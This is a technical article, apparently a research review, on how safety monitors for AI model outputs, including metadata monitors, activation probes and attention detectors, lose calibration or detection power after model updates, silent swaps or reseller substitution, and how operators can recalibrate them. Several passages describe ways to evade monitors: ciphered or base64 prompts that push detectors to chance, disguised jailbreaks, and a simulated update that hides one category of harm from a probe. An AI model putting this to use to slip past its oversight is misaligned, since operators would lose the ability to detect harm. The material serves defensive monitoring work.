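The bell curve in the worked example has μ₀ = 0 and σ₀ = 1. Suppose that after the update μ₁ = 0.4 and σ₁ = 1.2. The old threshold of 2.326 is now (2.326 − 0.4) / 1.2 = 1.61 new standard deviations above the new mean, and the false-positive rate is 5.4%. The shift alone would have given 2.7%, and the stretch alone 2.6%.

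The researchers measured how often the predicted change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change. Each measurement covers one update at one layer of the model.

| Measurements | Shift and stretch | Shift alone |
|---|---|---|
| All 63 from the second group of updates | 90.5% | 73.0% |
| The 22 of these where the rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5 | 77.3% | 40.9% |
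| The 120 from the first group where the rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5 | 85.8% | 26.7% |

The 90.5% figure is the fairest test of the formula because Shire and Kim fixed their prediction before they had any of the second group's test scores. But it includes 41 measurements where little changed, which are easy to predict, so the 77.3% figure better shows how well the formula explains real damage. Knowing the stretch as well as the shift clearly helps.

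The formula can explain a change afterwards but can't forecast it, because μ₁ and σ₁ come from the same harmless prompts whose false-positive rate it estimates. It did worse when the researchers simulated updates by adding a constant to every score, coming within a factor of 1.5 in only 65.6% of cases. All the errors larger than that were on downward shifts, which are the ones that make a monitor miss more harm. The researchers suspected that the upper tail of the scores was heavier than a bell curve's, but that explanation failed one of the four tests they had set for it.

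The formula also doesn't cover harmful prompts. In these 18 cases, their scores mostly moved with those of the harmless prompts, which is why AUROC was so stable, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

### Thresholds that fail before rankings

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, found a similar pattern when they changed the prompts but not the model. Their detector judges whether a prompt is harmful from the model's attention, or how strongly it draws on particular earlier tokens. The detector gives a score from 0 to 1 and raises an alarm at 0.5. The table gives AUROC and F1. For the last column, the researchers chose a new threshold using labelled examples of the new prompts.

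| Prompts | AUROC | F1, old threshold | F1, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training prompts | 0.985 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised requests | 0.850 | 0.559 | 0.664 |
| Chinese translations | 0.802 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| French translations | 0.778 | 0.688 | 0.749 |

Luo and colleagues summarise this as "Thresholds fail before rankings". The evidence is clearest for WildJailbreak, where F1 fell by 0.366 and AUROC by only 0.135. For the Chinese translations, the losses were almost equal, at 0.194 and 0.183, and moving the threshold didn't help. The two measures also aren't really on the same scale, and F1 depends on the share of harmful prompts.

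Some of the loss was avoidable. The detector's scores had never matched real probabilities, even on the original prompts. After the researchers corrected this with labelled prompts from the original source, F1 on WildJailbreak rose to 0.667, close to the 0.678 that the best possible threshold would give.

In another test, the researchers set a threshold from harmless prompts alone, at a fixed false-positive rate, which is closer to how the operator of a metadata monitor would work. The threshold transferred well to paraphrases, but on WildJailbreak it caught only 3% of harmful prompts, compared with 25% for the ideal threshold. The researchers attribute this to a change in the highest scores of harmless prompts. A threshold for a strict false-positive target depends almost entirely on those few scores. For example, with 1,000 harmless prompts and a 1% target, the threshold falls near the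 tenth-highest score.

### When the scores no longer separate

The attention score can also stop separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. When Luo and colleagues encoded all their test prompts, both harmful and harmless, in base64 or with simple letter-substitution ciphers, the score's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52. No new threshold or rescaling could have restored the separation.

A metadata monitor would no longer separate failing runs from normal ones if the new model behaved the same way in both. Suppose an old agent repeated a failed search nine times and the new one gives up after two. The new agent still fails, but it makes about as many tool calls as in a normal run.

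Sometimes the measurements are still informative and only the monitor's way of combining them is out of date. Dubey's monitor fell to chance when it moved from Qwen to Llama, but it worked again after refitting. An operator may need to try a new threshold and then a new baseline before concluding that the measurements have become useless. Shire and Kim cite a study of artificial scores by Varshney, *Cosine similarity is not evidence* (2026), in which a new threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost to a shift but less than half of the accuracy lost to a weaker signal.

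### When refusals become long

The order of the scores can reverse if developers change how a model refuses. A long answer to a harmful request is a sign of compliance only if the model's refusals are short. Starting with GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI has trained its models to refuse differently.

Earlier OpenAI models learned either to comply fully or to refuse, according to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, an article that explains the change. The new method judges the answer instead of the request. As Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in the accompanying paper, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, one model scores each training answer for safety and another for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

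reward = helpfulness × safety.

An answer can count as helpful by doing what the user asked, or by explaining the refusal and offering safe alternatives. Some invented scores show how this favours longer refusals:

| Answer to a dangerous request | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-sentence refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with reasons and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

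The paper gives a real example with a question about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's older model o3 fully answered an innocent-sounding version, but when the question was reworded to sound more malicious, it replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." GPT-5 declined even the innocent-sounding version, in about 165 words that included advice on regulations and two offers of other help. A monitor that flags outputs over 100 words would flag GPT-5's safe answer and pass o3's refusal.

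A more controlled comparison suggests that the training method itself causes the change. Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one with the old method and one with the new. On malicious requests, the average helpfulness of safe answers was more than one point higher with the new method, on a scale from 1 to 4 where a bare refusal scores 1. The scale measures helpfulness, not length, but an answer that offers reasons and alternatives is likely to be longer than a bare refusal.

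*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend from outside the company. The researchers sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and used GPT-5.5 to classify the refusals. A bare refusal gives no reason. The last column counts refusals that also provide some safe help.

| Model | Refusals | Bare refusals | Refusals with safe help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 157 | 92% | 7% |
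| GPT-5 | 176 | 23% | 66% |
| GPT-5.3 | 175 | 9% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 183 | 77% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 171 | 4% | 44% |

The change isn't steady, as GPT-5.3 gave safe help less often than GPT-5 did. The last column is less reliable than the others because GPT-5.5's labels matched human labels on only 83% of the test cases for that feature. But an operator who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5, or from Llama to Claude, would have seen a very different kind of refusal.

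The providers blocked about 10% of the prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 and returned no answer from the model. A monitor of those models could therefore receive both long refusals and empty ones.

The refusals that developers use as training examples can differ widely in length. When Zhang and colleagues had a chat model write such refusals, the average length was 36 words. After the researchers weakened the model's habit of starting with a stock refusal, the average was 117 words.

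In an invented example of a complete reversal, a model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 80 and complies with 20, and the monitor flags answers longer than 100 words.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 80 of 20 words | 20 of 30 words, 60 of 250 words |
| Unsafe answers | 20 of 200 words | 20 of 200 words |
| Refusals flagged | 0 | 60 |
| Unsafe answers flagged | 20 | 20 |
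| AUROC | 1 | 0.25 |

The operator would see many more alarms and might raise the limit to 225 words. The monitor would then miss all 20 unsafe answers and still flag the 60 long refusals.

These studies show that refusals have changed, but not that they are now longer than unsafe answers. A model that complies with a request for long instructions will often still write more than it would in a refusal. Refusals and unsafe answers are therefore more likely to overlap more in length than to have completely swapped order. The effect would be even smaller on ordinary traffic, where length was already a poor sign of harm.

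Luo and colleagues measured a reversal, though with an attention score rather than metadata. The score was good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. But when they disguised 100 harmful requests and checked which ones got a harmful answer from Llama, the successful attacks usually scored lower than the failed ones (AUROC 0.22). They then kept the prompts and Llama's scores but had other models write the answers. The AUROC was 0.49 for Mistral, which is about chance, and 0.16 for Qwen, where successful attacks again tended to score lower, though Qwen gave only ten harmful answers.

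### How much of this applies to metadata

If a new model changes all the scores in a way that keeps their order, AUROC stays the same, but the rates at a fixed threshold usually change. This is true of any score, whether it comes from activations, response times or token counts. When only the writing speed changes, Shire and Kim's formula is exact, because every response time shifts and shrinks by the same rule.

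It is less clear that metadata scores really do move in such a simple way. A linear probe turns an equal shift in activations into an equal shift in scores, but many metadata monitors aren't linear. Consider a monitor that measures how far an answer's length is from an average of 180 tokens, in either direction, and divides by the standard deviation of 60. The new model writes 60 more tokens in every answer:

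| Answer | Old length | Old score | New length | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 40 | 2.33 | 100 | 1.33 |
| Harmless | 260 | 1.33 | 320 | 2.33 |

With a threshold of 2.2, the monitor flagged the unsafe answer on the old model but flags the harmless one on the new model. Both answers' lengths shifted by the same amount, yet the order of their scores reversed. A monitor that adds up deviations over a run, as Dubey's does, can also rank runs differently when every step shifts by the same amount.

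Counts pose a different problem because an agent makes a whole number of tool calls, so many runs have the same score. A slight change in the agent's behavior may leave the false-positive rate unchanged, or it may push a whole group of runs over the threshold at once. A formula based on the mean and standard deviation could miss that jump in the false-positive rate.

The probe experiment also kept the text and its labels fixed. A harmful prompt is still harmful after the update, so Shire and Kim could compare the same items before and after. But a metadata monitor usually scores the model's output, which changes when the model is replaced. The new model may refuse a request that the old one answered, leaving no unsafe output to detect. The true-positive rates before and after the swap would describe different sets of outputs, and even a perfectly corrected threshold wouldn't make the rates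 equal.

The updates in the probe study were mild compared with many real replacements. The new model was always the same size as the old one and usually came from the same developer's next stage of training, whereas an operator who changes vendors gets a model with a different history. In the transfer tests on metadata, the ranking often got much worse, as it did for Dubey's monitor and LOS-Net. A monitor is easiest to repair when its ranking is still good and only its threshold is wrong, but no published test has shown that this is usually the case for metadata monitors.

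## Why can a monitor stop working without anyone noticing?

After the model is replaced, a metadata monitor can lose much of its ability to detect harm without producing an error. Each of the new model's answers still has a length, a response time and an entropy, so the monitor still computes a score and compares it with the threshold.

Staff also get little evidence of what the monitor misses. When an output raises an alarm, someone may review it and find out whether the alarm was false. An unsafe output that scores below the threshold goes through, and nobody labels it. The operator may hear about it only if a user complains.

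### Fewer alarms and fewer detections

Suppose a service produces a million outputs a day, ten of them unsafe. Its monitor uses the bell-curve scores from the previous section, with a threshold that 1% of harmless outputs exceed. Then the service switches to a new model, which lowers every score by 0.5.

| Daily average | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 10,000 | 2,360 |
| Unsafe outputs detected | 5.7 | 3.7 |
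| Unsafe outputs missed | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Alarms for each real detection | 1,760 | 635 |

This looks to the staff like an improvement, because they have about three quarters fewer alarms to review and each alarm is almost three times as likely to be real. An actual update can have a larger effect. In the one update where Shire and Kim's probe failed open, detection halved, and false alarms in a service of this size would have fallen from about 10,000 a day to about 600.

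Few services can review 10,000 alarms a day. Staff who did would probably notice within about a week that they were finding fewer unsafe outputs. If staff instead check a random 1% of alarms, they find an unsafe output about every 18 days with the old model and every 27 days with the new one. The shortfall would take more than a year and a half to exceed two standard deviations, and by then the operator may well have changed the model again.

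The drop in alarms is much easier to see, but it could have a harmless cause. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless messages in one public collection of chats flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless messages in another. Thresholds that flagged 1% in the second collection flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% in the first. Those monitors judged users' requests rather than output metadata, but the result suggests that a change of users alone could cut alarms as much as the new model does in the example.

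### When alarms multiply instead

If the new model raises every score by 0.5, false alarms go from 10,000 to about 34,000 a day. Staff will notice, but they may start ignoring alarms, or raise the threshold until the number returns to normal.

Raising the threshold works if all scores have risen equally. But suppose only the harmless scores rise by 0.5, perhaps because the new model writes longer refusals. At the old threshold the monitor still detects 57% of unsafe outputs. If staff raise the threshold until they get 10,000 false alarms again, detection falls to 37%. This is the same loss as in the first example, and the number of alarms now looks normal.

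A higher threshold can also delay detection. *KAISEN* (2026) tested a monitor for detecting changes in models that predict patients' risk of disease. Raising the monitor's threshold from four to eight standard deviations cut false alarms more than fivefold and reduced the number of artificial changes it detected only from 41 to 38. But the average delay nearly doubled, so a degraded model scored about 3,400 patients before the alarm instead of 1,800.

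*ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed set of rules for clinical AI systems, guards against too many alarms by setting a ceiling on a measure of alert fatigue. When the measure passes the ceiling, the threshold goes back to "shadow mode", in which the system records its verdicts but doesn't act on them. A fall in alarms doesn't trigger this response. *ClinGuard* also requires recalibration when the acting model changes, but that helps only if the operator knows about the change.

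### How a model changes under the same name

Aliases are the best-documented way for a model to change without any action by the customer. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company updated the model behind the name "chat-latest" on 24 June 2026. The notice was public, but a customer's program could have kept using the name even if no one had read the notice.

An alias doesn't always move to a new release immediately. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a developer complained that "gpt-4o" still didn't point to a version released six months earlier. An operator therefore can't tell from a model's release date when the alias switched to it.

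Customers can avoid this by requesting a dated version. The same thread quotes guidance that the provider won't make changes that affect these versions' outputs. But dated versions expire. A customer's post, *Clarification needed*, lists four dated GPT-5 models that OpenAI plans to shut down on 10 December 2026. OpenAI gives notice so that customers can test replacements, though it warns that preview models may be withdrawn at short notice. A program can also look up a model's shutdown date, so an operator can plan to check the monitor before the switch.

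Companies that host open models may change them more often. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on models with public weights. That is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. They found none in 6.9 endpoint-years of monitoring OpenAI's own service, but one in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure.

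These changes were only suspected, because the researchers couldn't see what the providers had done. When they asked some of the providers, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, although Nebius said it made changes regularly. Quantisation, new hardware and new software could all produce the same kind of signal, so the study can't show how many providers had quantised a model.

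In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints within 23 days. According to a public changelog, one of these changes occurred because Together AI, a hosting company, had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Customers who kept using the old name got answers from a model twice the size.

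Faulty routing can affect only some of the traffic, which mixes normal and abnormal outputs under one model name, so a monitor's averages over all the traffic may move only slightly. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. One of them sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The symptoms also differed between hardware platforms. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), states that the company had put a remedy in place for each known problem by 12 September and closed the incident five days later.

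Resellers can have a financial reason to hide a switch. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) describes a reseller that answers the first turns of a conversation with the model the customer paid for and hands the rest to a cheaper one. Since each request includes the whole conversation so far, the later turns cost the most. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, switching after turn four saved 52% to 61% of the bill. Such a reseller could also falsify the metadata it sends back, so a customer should measure answer length independently.

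### When the settings change and the weights don't

An operator can pin the right model and still see a shift in its output. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The models' weights stayed the same. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days later because, together with other prompt changes, it had made the agent's code worse.

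A monitor that flagged unusually long answers from Claude Code would probably have flagged fewer during those four days, for a reason unrelated to safety. The instruction was one of three overlapping changes, each affecting different users at different times. Anthropic says the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation, and that its own tests didn't initially reproduce the problems. An outside operator with fewer tests could easily have missed them.

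Software around the model can also change token counts. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI made background compaction the default in its Agents API. Compaction shortens an agent's stored history so the agent can keep working, and OpenAI warns that running it in the background may use more tokens. A monitor that adds up tokens over a run could record an increase even though the agent is doing the same work.

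### Can an operator detect the change?

The measurements that feed a monitor can also show that the model has changed. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, had several models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. They compared simple statistics of these texts using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two distributions:

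D = largest value of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|.

For word counts, F₁(x) is the share of texts in the first sample with at most x words, and F₂(x) is the same share in the second. If 60% of the old texts have at most 100 words and only 35% of the new ones do, D is at least 0.25.

Word count was one of the best statistics. With 11,000 texts per sample, it detected a three-percentage-point change in the mix of two old OpenAI models 97% of the time but never detected a two-point change. With 22,000 texts, it detected a two-point change 84% of the time.

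The sharp limit follows from the test. With n texts in each sample, a gap is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds about

1.36 × √(2 / n),

which is 0.018 for 11,000 texts. If only a share δ of the texts changes from one model to the other, the gap is δ times what it would be for a complete swap. A change of three points is therefore detectable if the complete swap has a gap of at least 0.61. For two points, the gap would have to be above 0.9, which means almost no overlap in length between the models.

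The two models were unusually easy to tell apart by length. Going by the published token totals, the newer one wrote about 284 tokens per text and the older one 107. The samples also seem to have overlapped heavily, which removes much of the random variation an operator would see.

A complete swap is much easier to detect than a small change in the mix. Even if the largest gap is only 0.1, about 370 outputs from each model are enough to detect it, and a service with a million outputs a day produces that many in about half a minute. But the test also detects changes in what users ask. With a full day's outputs in each sample, a gap of 0.002 is significant, and Sundays probably differ from Mondays by more than that. Operators can avoid this by sending the same prompts each time.

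Fixed prompts can reveal very small changes. In the 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the single letter "x" and recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely first tokens in the reply. If aᵢ is a token's average log-probability in the first period and bᵢ its average in the second, then the difference over n tokens is

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n.

Suppose two tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.5 and −1.2 at first, then −0.9 and −0.7. S is the average size of the two changes, (0.4 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.45. The method compares S with the normal variation between identical requests. In tests on deliberately altered open models, it had an AUROC of 0.915. Hourly checks would have cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities.

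In a 2026 study, Chauvin and colleagues avoid this problem by using prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the reply. At temperature 0 the software picks the most likely token, so a tiny change in the model can change which one it picks. They find such prompts by sending random short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce different replies. Later they send the same prompts again and check whether the replies still vary in the same way. On altered open models, the method had an AUROC of 0.90 and cost about $2.20 a year.

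Both methods can detect as little as one step of extra training, which would rarely affect a monitor. An operator can use them to decide when to check the monitor, but not to determine whether it still works.

### When the new model copies the old one

A substitute model is harder to detect if it takes over a conversation that another model began. Tian trained a classifier to recognise models from their text and set it to flag about 5% of genuine Claude Sonnet 5.5 answers as coming from another model. When Claude Haiku 5.5 had written the whole conversation, the classifier flagged 87% of Haiku's answers. When Sonnet had written the first four turns, the rate fell to 54%. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash replacing Sonnet, it fell from 97% to 72%.

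The new model had picked up the style of the earlier answers. When Tian had another model reword those answers, much of the effect disappeared. Training the classifier on conversations that included a model switch raised detection of Haiku only from 54% to 62%. The classifier reads text, but a model that copies the style of earlier answers probably also copies their length to some extent, which would make the switch harder to detect from metadata too.

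Long conversations also cause false alarms. Tian prompted models for random numbers and compared the answers with those from fresh conversations. In long conversations, this test flagged the genuine Sonnet 28% of the time and the genuine Gemma-3-27B every time. Asking a model for its name is also unreliable, since DeepSeek's answer was "ChatGPT" in 64% of fresh conversations.

Tian's solution is to send the same conversation to the official model a few times and rank the reseller's answer among the official ones. With four official answers, a genuine fifth one has a 20% chance of ranking last, so one turn is weak evidence. After four turns, the combined test caught 81% of substitutes and falsely flagged 5.6% of honest conversations. The 16 extra requests cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. Any score can be used to rank the answers, including their length, but a weak score will miss more substitutes.

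This test requires access to the official model, while other approaches need the provider's help. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding a statistical mark in the summaries of reasoning that some models show with their answers. An auditor with a secret key can then check which model wrote the summary. The provider has to install the mark, so an ordinary customer can't use this method to check an uncooperative reseller.

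### Checking the monitor after an update

Once an operator knows the model has changed, the next step is to check the monitor. Shire and Kim compared several checks on their activation probes, using 156 single-layer measurements from their first group of updates. They counted a probe as damaged if its false-positive rate had at least doubled or fallen by at least half. On average, about 103 of the 156 were damaged.

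| Check | Damaged probes flagged | Undamaged probes passed |
|---|---|---|
| Has AUROC fallen by at least 0.05, or below 0.70? | 1.9% | 100% |
| Has the estimated false-positive rate doubled or halved? | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Has the counted false-positive rate doubled or halved? | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Has the distribution of harmless scores changed (Kolmogorov–Smirnov test)? | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC check missed almost all the damage because the ranking had hardly changed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found the most damage but also flagged nearly half of the undamaged probes. It responds to any change in the score distribution, while the false-positive rate depends only on how many scores reach the threshold.

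Those extra false alarms matter more when damage is rare. If ten of 100 updates damage a monitor, the estimated-rate check would flag about nine of them and about nine of the 90 harmless ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would flag almost all ten, but also about 41 harmless ones, so operators might soon stop taking its warnings seriously.

The estimated-rate check runs stored harmless prompts through the new model and calculates the mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ of their scores. With μ₀ and σ₀ for the old model and T for the threshold, it estimates how much the false-positive rate has changed:

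G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁) / σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀) / σ₀)].

The check raises a flag if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example of a million outputs a day, T is 2.326, μ₀ is 0, μ₁ is −0.5 and both standard deviations are 1. G is then 0.00236 / 0.01, or 0.24, so the check raises a flag. If scores fall by only 0.24 instead of 0.5, G is 0.51 and the check raises no flag, although detection drops from 57% to 47%.

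Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well and doesn't assume a bell curve. But few prompts reach a strict threshold, so if the operator expects 10 out of 1,000, chance alone can easily make the count 7 or 13. The formula uses all 1,000 scores, so a few unusual ones affect it less.

Some of the results behind the averages are poor. After the update from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to its chat version, the estimated-rate check found only about a third of the few damaged probes. None of the nine cases measured was fail-open at the layers the researchers had chosen for their probes, so the table provides less evidence about this quiet kind of failure. When Shire and Kim simulated shifts in both directions, the check caught 95.1% of the damage but passed only 56.8% of the undamaged probes.

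### What harmless examples can't reveal

Checks that use only harmless prompts cannot detect a change that affects only unsafe outputs. If the unsafe mean falls from 2.5 to 1, as in one of the previous section's examples, the service still gets 10,000 false alarms a day and G stays at 1, but the service detects only 0.9 unsafe outputs a day instead of 5.7.

Testing all the traffic wouldn't help. Ten unsafe outputs in a million can change the overall distribution by at most 0.00001. With a day's outputs in each sample, the smallest gap the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect is nearly 200 times larger. Only labelled unsafe examples can show how many unsafe outputs the monitor now misses.

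Even a check that uses labelled examples can miss a loss of detection if the operator combines different kinds of harm. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the model update and tries to hide one category of harmful prompts from the probe. For one of the three categories they targeted, the attack succeeded in three of five training runs. In those runs, detection in that category fell by at least ten percentage points, but neither the AUROC check nor the estimated-rate check raised an alarm. The AUROC check used harmful prompts, but the other categories masked the loss.

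Canary prompts, a separate set of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts for each category, revealed all three successful attacks. They measured the damage only roughly, and their estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual loss in five of nine cases. Shire and Kim designed this check after seeing the attack's results and didn't test it against an attacker who knew the prompts. An ordinary update could cause a similar loss if the developer changed how the model handles one kind of request, and an operator with no canary prompts of that kind would probably miss it.

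## Can recalibration be made routine?

Recalibration can be routine if an operator has a good set of reference prompts and can check the new model's outputs quickly. Calculating a new threshold takes seconds and usually brings the false-positive rate back to its target. However, the monitor may still detect less harm than before, and the threshold works only for traffic that resembles the reference set.

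### From a new model to a new threshold

No published study seems to have tested a complete recalibration procedure on a metadata monitor, but the results so far suggest these steps:

1. Start when the vendor announces a new version, when the logs show a different model name, or when a check for unannounced changes raises a flag.
2. Fix the model version, system prompt, temperature and tools before collecting any data.
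3. Send the reference prompts to the new model under the conditions that users will get.
4. Check that the new outputs are harmless and remove any that aren't.
5. If the monitor has a normal baseline, refit it on some of these outputs. Set the threshold from the rest.
6. Run the canary prompts, label the outputs, and count how many unsafe ones the monitor flags in each category of harm.
7. Record the model version, settings, reference set, threshold and measured rates.
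8. Release the new model with its new threshold, and keep the old model and its threshold available as a pair.

Step 5 uses separate outputs because a baseline fits the outputs it came from better than it fits new ones. A threshold set on the same outputs the baseline came from would be too low, and the monitor would raise too many false alarms. Dubey therefore takes the threshold from healthy runs that were not used to fit the prediction formula.

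An operator can go back to the old model only while the vendor still offers it, which it may not do after an unannounced change. If it doesn't, the operator could send every output to a slower content monitor until the new threshold is ready.

### Why the operator needs new outputs

Shire and Kim could reuse stored prompts because their probes evaluated prompts, but a stored answer's length and response time come from the model that wrote it. The operator could feed old answers through the new model to get new token probabilities, as Shapiro and colleagues did in their transfer test, but the text would still be the old model's, so the operator would need newly generated answers to see how the new model behaves.

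Dubey concludes that healthy runs must also use the same temperature and tools as the live service and cover the same range of response times. If an operator runs the reference prompts at night on a quiet server, the response-time threshold will be too low for the next morning. An agent also needs test copies of its tools, or the reference runs will take real actions, such as sending emails. But a test copy may respond faster than the real tool, which distorts the timing.

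The operator has to check the new outputs because a harmless prompt can still get a harmful answer. Any unsafe outputs left in the reference set tend to push the threshold up. Suppose the operator wants a 1% false-positive rate and sets the threshold to flag the ten highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs, but the top five are unsafe and nobody has noticed. Only five of the flagged outputs are safe, so the real false-positive rate will be about 0.5%, and the monitor will miss more harm than the operator expects.

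A simpler alternative to this check is to keep the share of alarms constant. Shire and Kim tested a version of this on their probes. They measured the share of unlabelled traffic that scored above the old threshold before the update, then chose a new threshold that the same share exceeded afterwards. When 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after, the false-positive rate was 0.98 to 1.09 times its target.

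The method failed when the share of harmful prompts was raised to 5% after the update. Harmful prompts then filled most of the top places in the ranking, which pushed the threshold up. In the seven cases that used one of the two prompt collections, false positives fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times the target, and the probes caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts. At a harmful share of 25%, they caught no more than 5%. An operator who keeps the number of alarms constant will therefore miss more harmful prompts during an attack than at other times.

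### The quantile rule

Let n be the number of harmless reference outputs and α the target false-positive rate. Calculate

r = α × (n + 1), rounded down,

and set the threshold at the r-th highest score. The monitor raises an alarm when a new output scores above it. With 1,000 outputs and a 1% target, α × (n + 1) is 10.01, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score.

The rule works because the next harmless output, if it comes from the same source as the reference outputs, is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. It scores above the threshold only if it takes one of the top ten places, and the probability of that is 10/1,001, or just under 1%. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026), which describes a way to detect hidden signals in generated text, uses the same argument but sets the threshold at the highest of 512 scores, so the probability that a new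 score exceeds it is at most 1/513.

This argument assumes exchangeability, which means that swapping the new output with any of the reference outputs would not change the probability of the data. It doesn't require the scores to follow a normal distribution or the monitor to be accurate. But exchangeability fails if the new output comes from a different model than the reference outputs, or if users now ask about different things than they did when the reference outputs were collected.

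When a monitor scores runs by a count, such as the number of tool calls, it may be impossible to hit the target false-positive rate exactly. Suppose the target is 1%, and of 1,000 harmless agent runs, 5 made more than nine tool calls and another 40 made exactly nine. The tenth-highest count, where a 1% threshold would fall, is nine. Flagging only runs above nine gives a false-positive rate of about 0.5%, and flagging runs with exactly nine as well gives about 4.5%. No threshold gives 1%, so the operator has to choose one of these rates or add another measurement to break the ties.

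### How many outputs are enough?

The usual margin of error for a measured rate p from n independent outputs, at 95% confidence, is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

A false-positive rate of 1% measured on 1,000 harmless outputs has a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points either way. A detection rate of 50% measured on 100 unsafe outputs has a margin of about 10 points. Halving either margin requires four times as many outputs.

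A threshold at the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores has similar uncertainty. Its false-positive rate averages 1% over many possible reference sets, but for any particular set the rate has a 95% chance of being between about 0.5% and 1.7%. For a service with a million outputs a day, that is about 5,000 to 17,000 false alarms daily.

Experiments show the same scatter. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) set thresholds for a watermark detector on 20 random splits of its data into groups of 200 and 800. The target was 5% false positives each time. The average was 4.84%, but individual results ranged from 2.38% to 8.62%. The standard deviation was 1.82 points, close to the 1.7 that chance alone would produce.

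An operator who wants more than a good average can ask for a threshold that is very likely to meet the target. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the smallest number of independent harmless examples that makes this possible:

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α),

where δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. The last column below uses δ = 5%, and the middle column gives the minimum for the quantile rule, which controls only the average.

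| Target false-positive rate | Fewest outputs to meet it on average | Fewest outputs to meet it with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

With only the minimum number of harmless outputs, the threshold is the highest score among them, so one unusual output could raise it above most unsafe scores. More data lets the operator choose a lower threshold. With 1,000 outputs and a 1% target, the 95% confidence version sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth. In the earlier bell-curve example, where unsafe scores average 2.5, this higher threshold lowers detection from 57% to about 47%.

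Collecting enough canary prompts is harder because the margin of error depends on how many unsafe outputs they produce. Suppose the old model gave unsafe answers to 100 of 500 canary prompts and the new one gives them to only 20. The margin of error for a detection rate of 50% grows from 10 percentage points to 22. A safer model therefore makes its monitor harder to test, and the operator may need thousands of canary prompts to get 100 unsafe outputs.

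### Counting runs instead of steps

The 1,000 outputs have to be independent, and each should be something on which a false alarm would cost the operator. Gao points out that researchers often count single steps when the operator pays for alarms on whole tasks. If a monitor flags 5% of harmless steps and a task has ten independent steps, it will flag

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

of harmless tasks. The remedy is to record the highest score in each run and apply the quantile rule to those. A thousand steps from 100 runs then count as 100 outputs, not 1,000. Ten answers to the same prompt aren't ten independent outputs either.

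By this count, many agent studies have too little data. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) used 51 safe runs to set thresholds for false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%. With 51 runs, the measured rate can only take values such as 0%, 2%, 3.9% and 5.9%. One of Gao's benchmarks had only 23 independent harmless cases available, too few even for a 10% target with 95% confidence. Gao's procedure reported that it couldn't set a threshold, which is better than reporting zero false alarms from a monitor that never fires.

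### Thresholds with a guarantee

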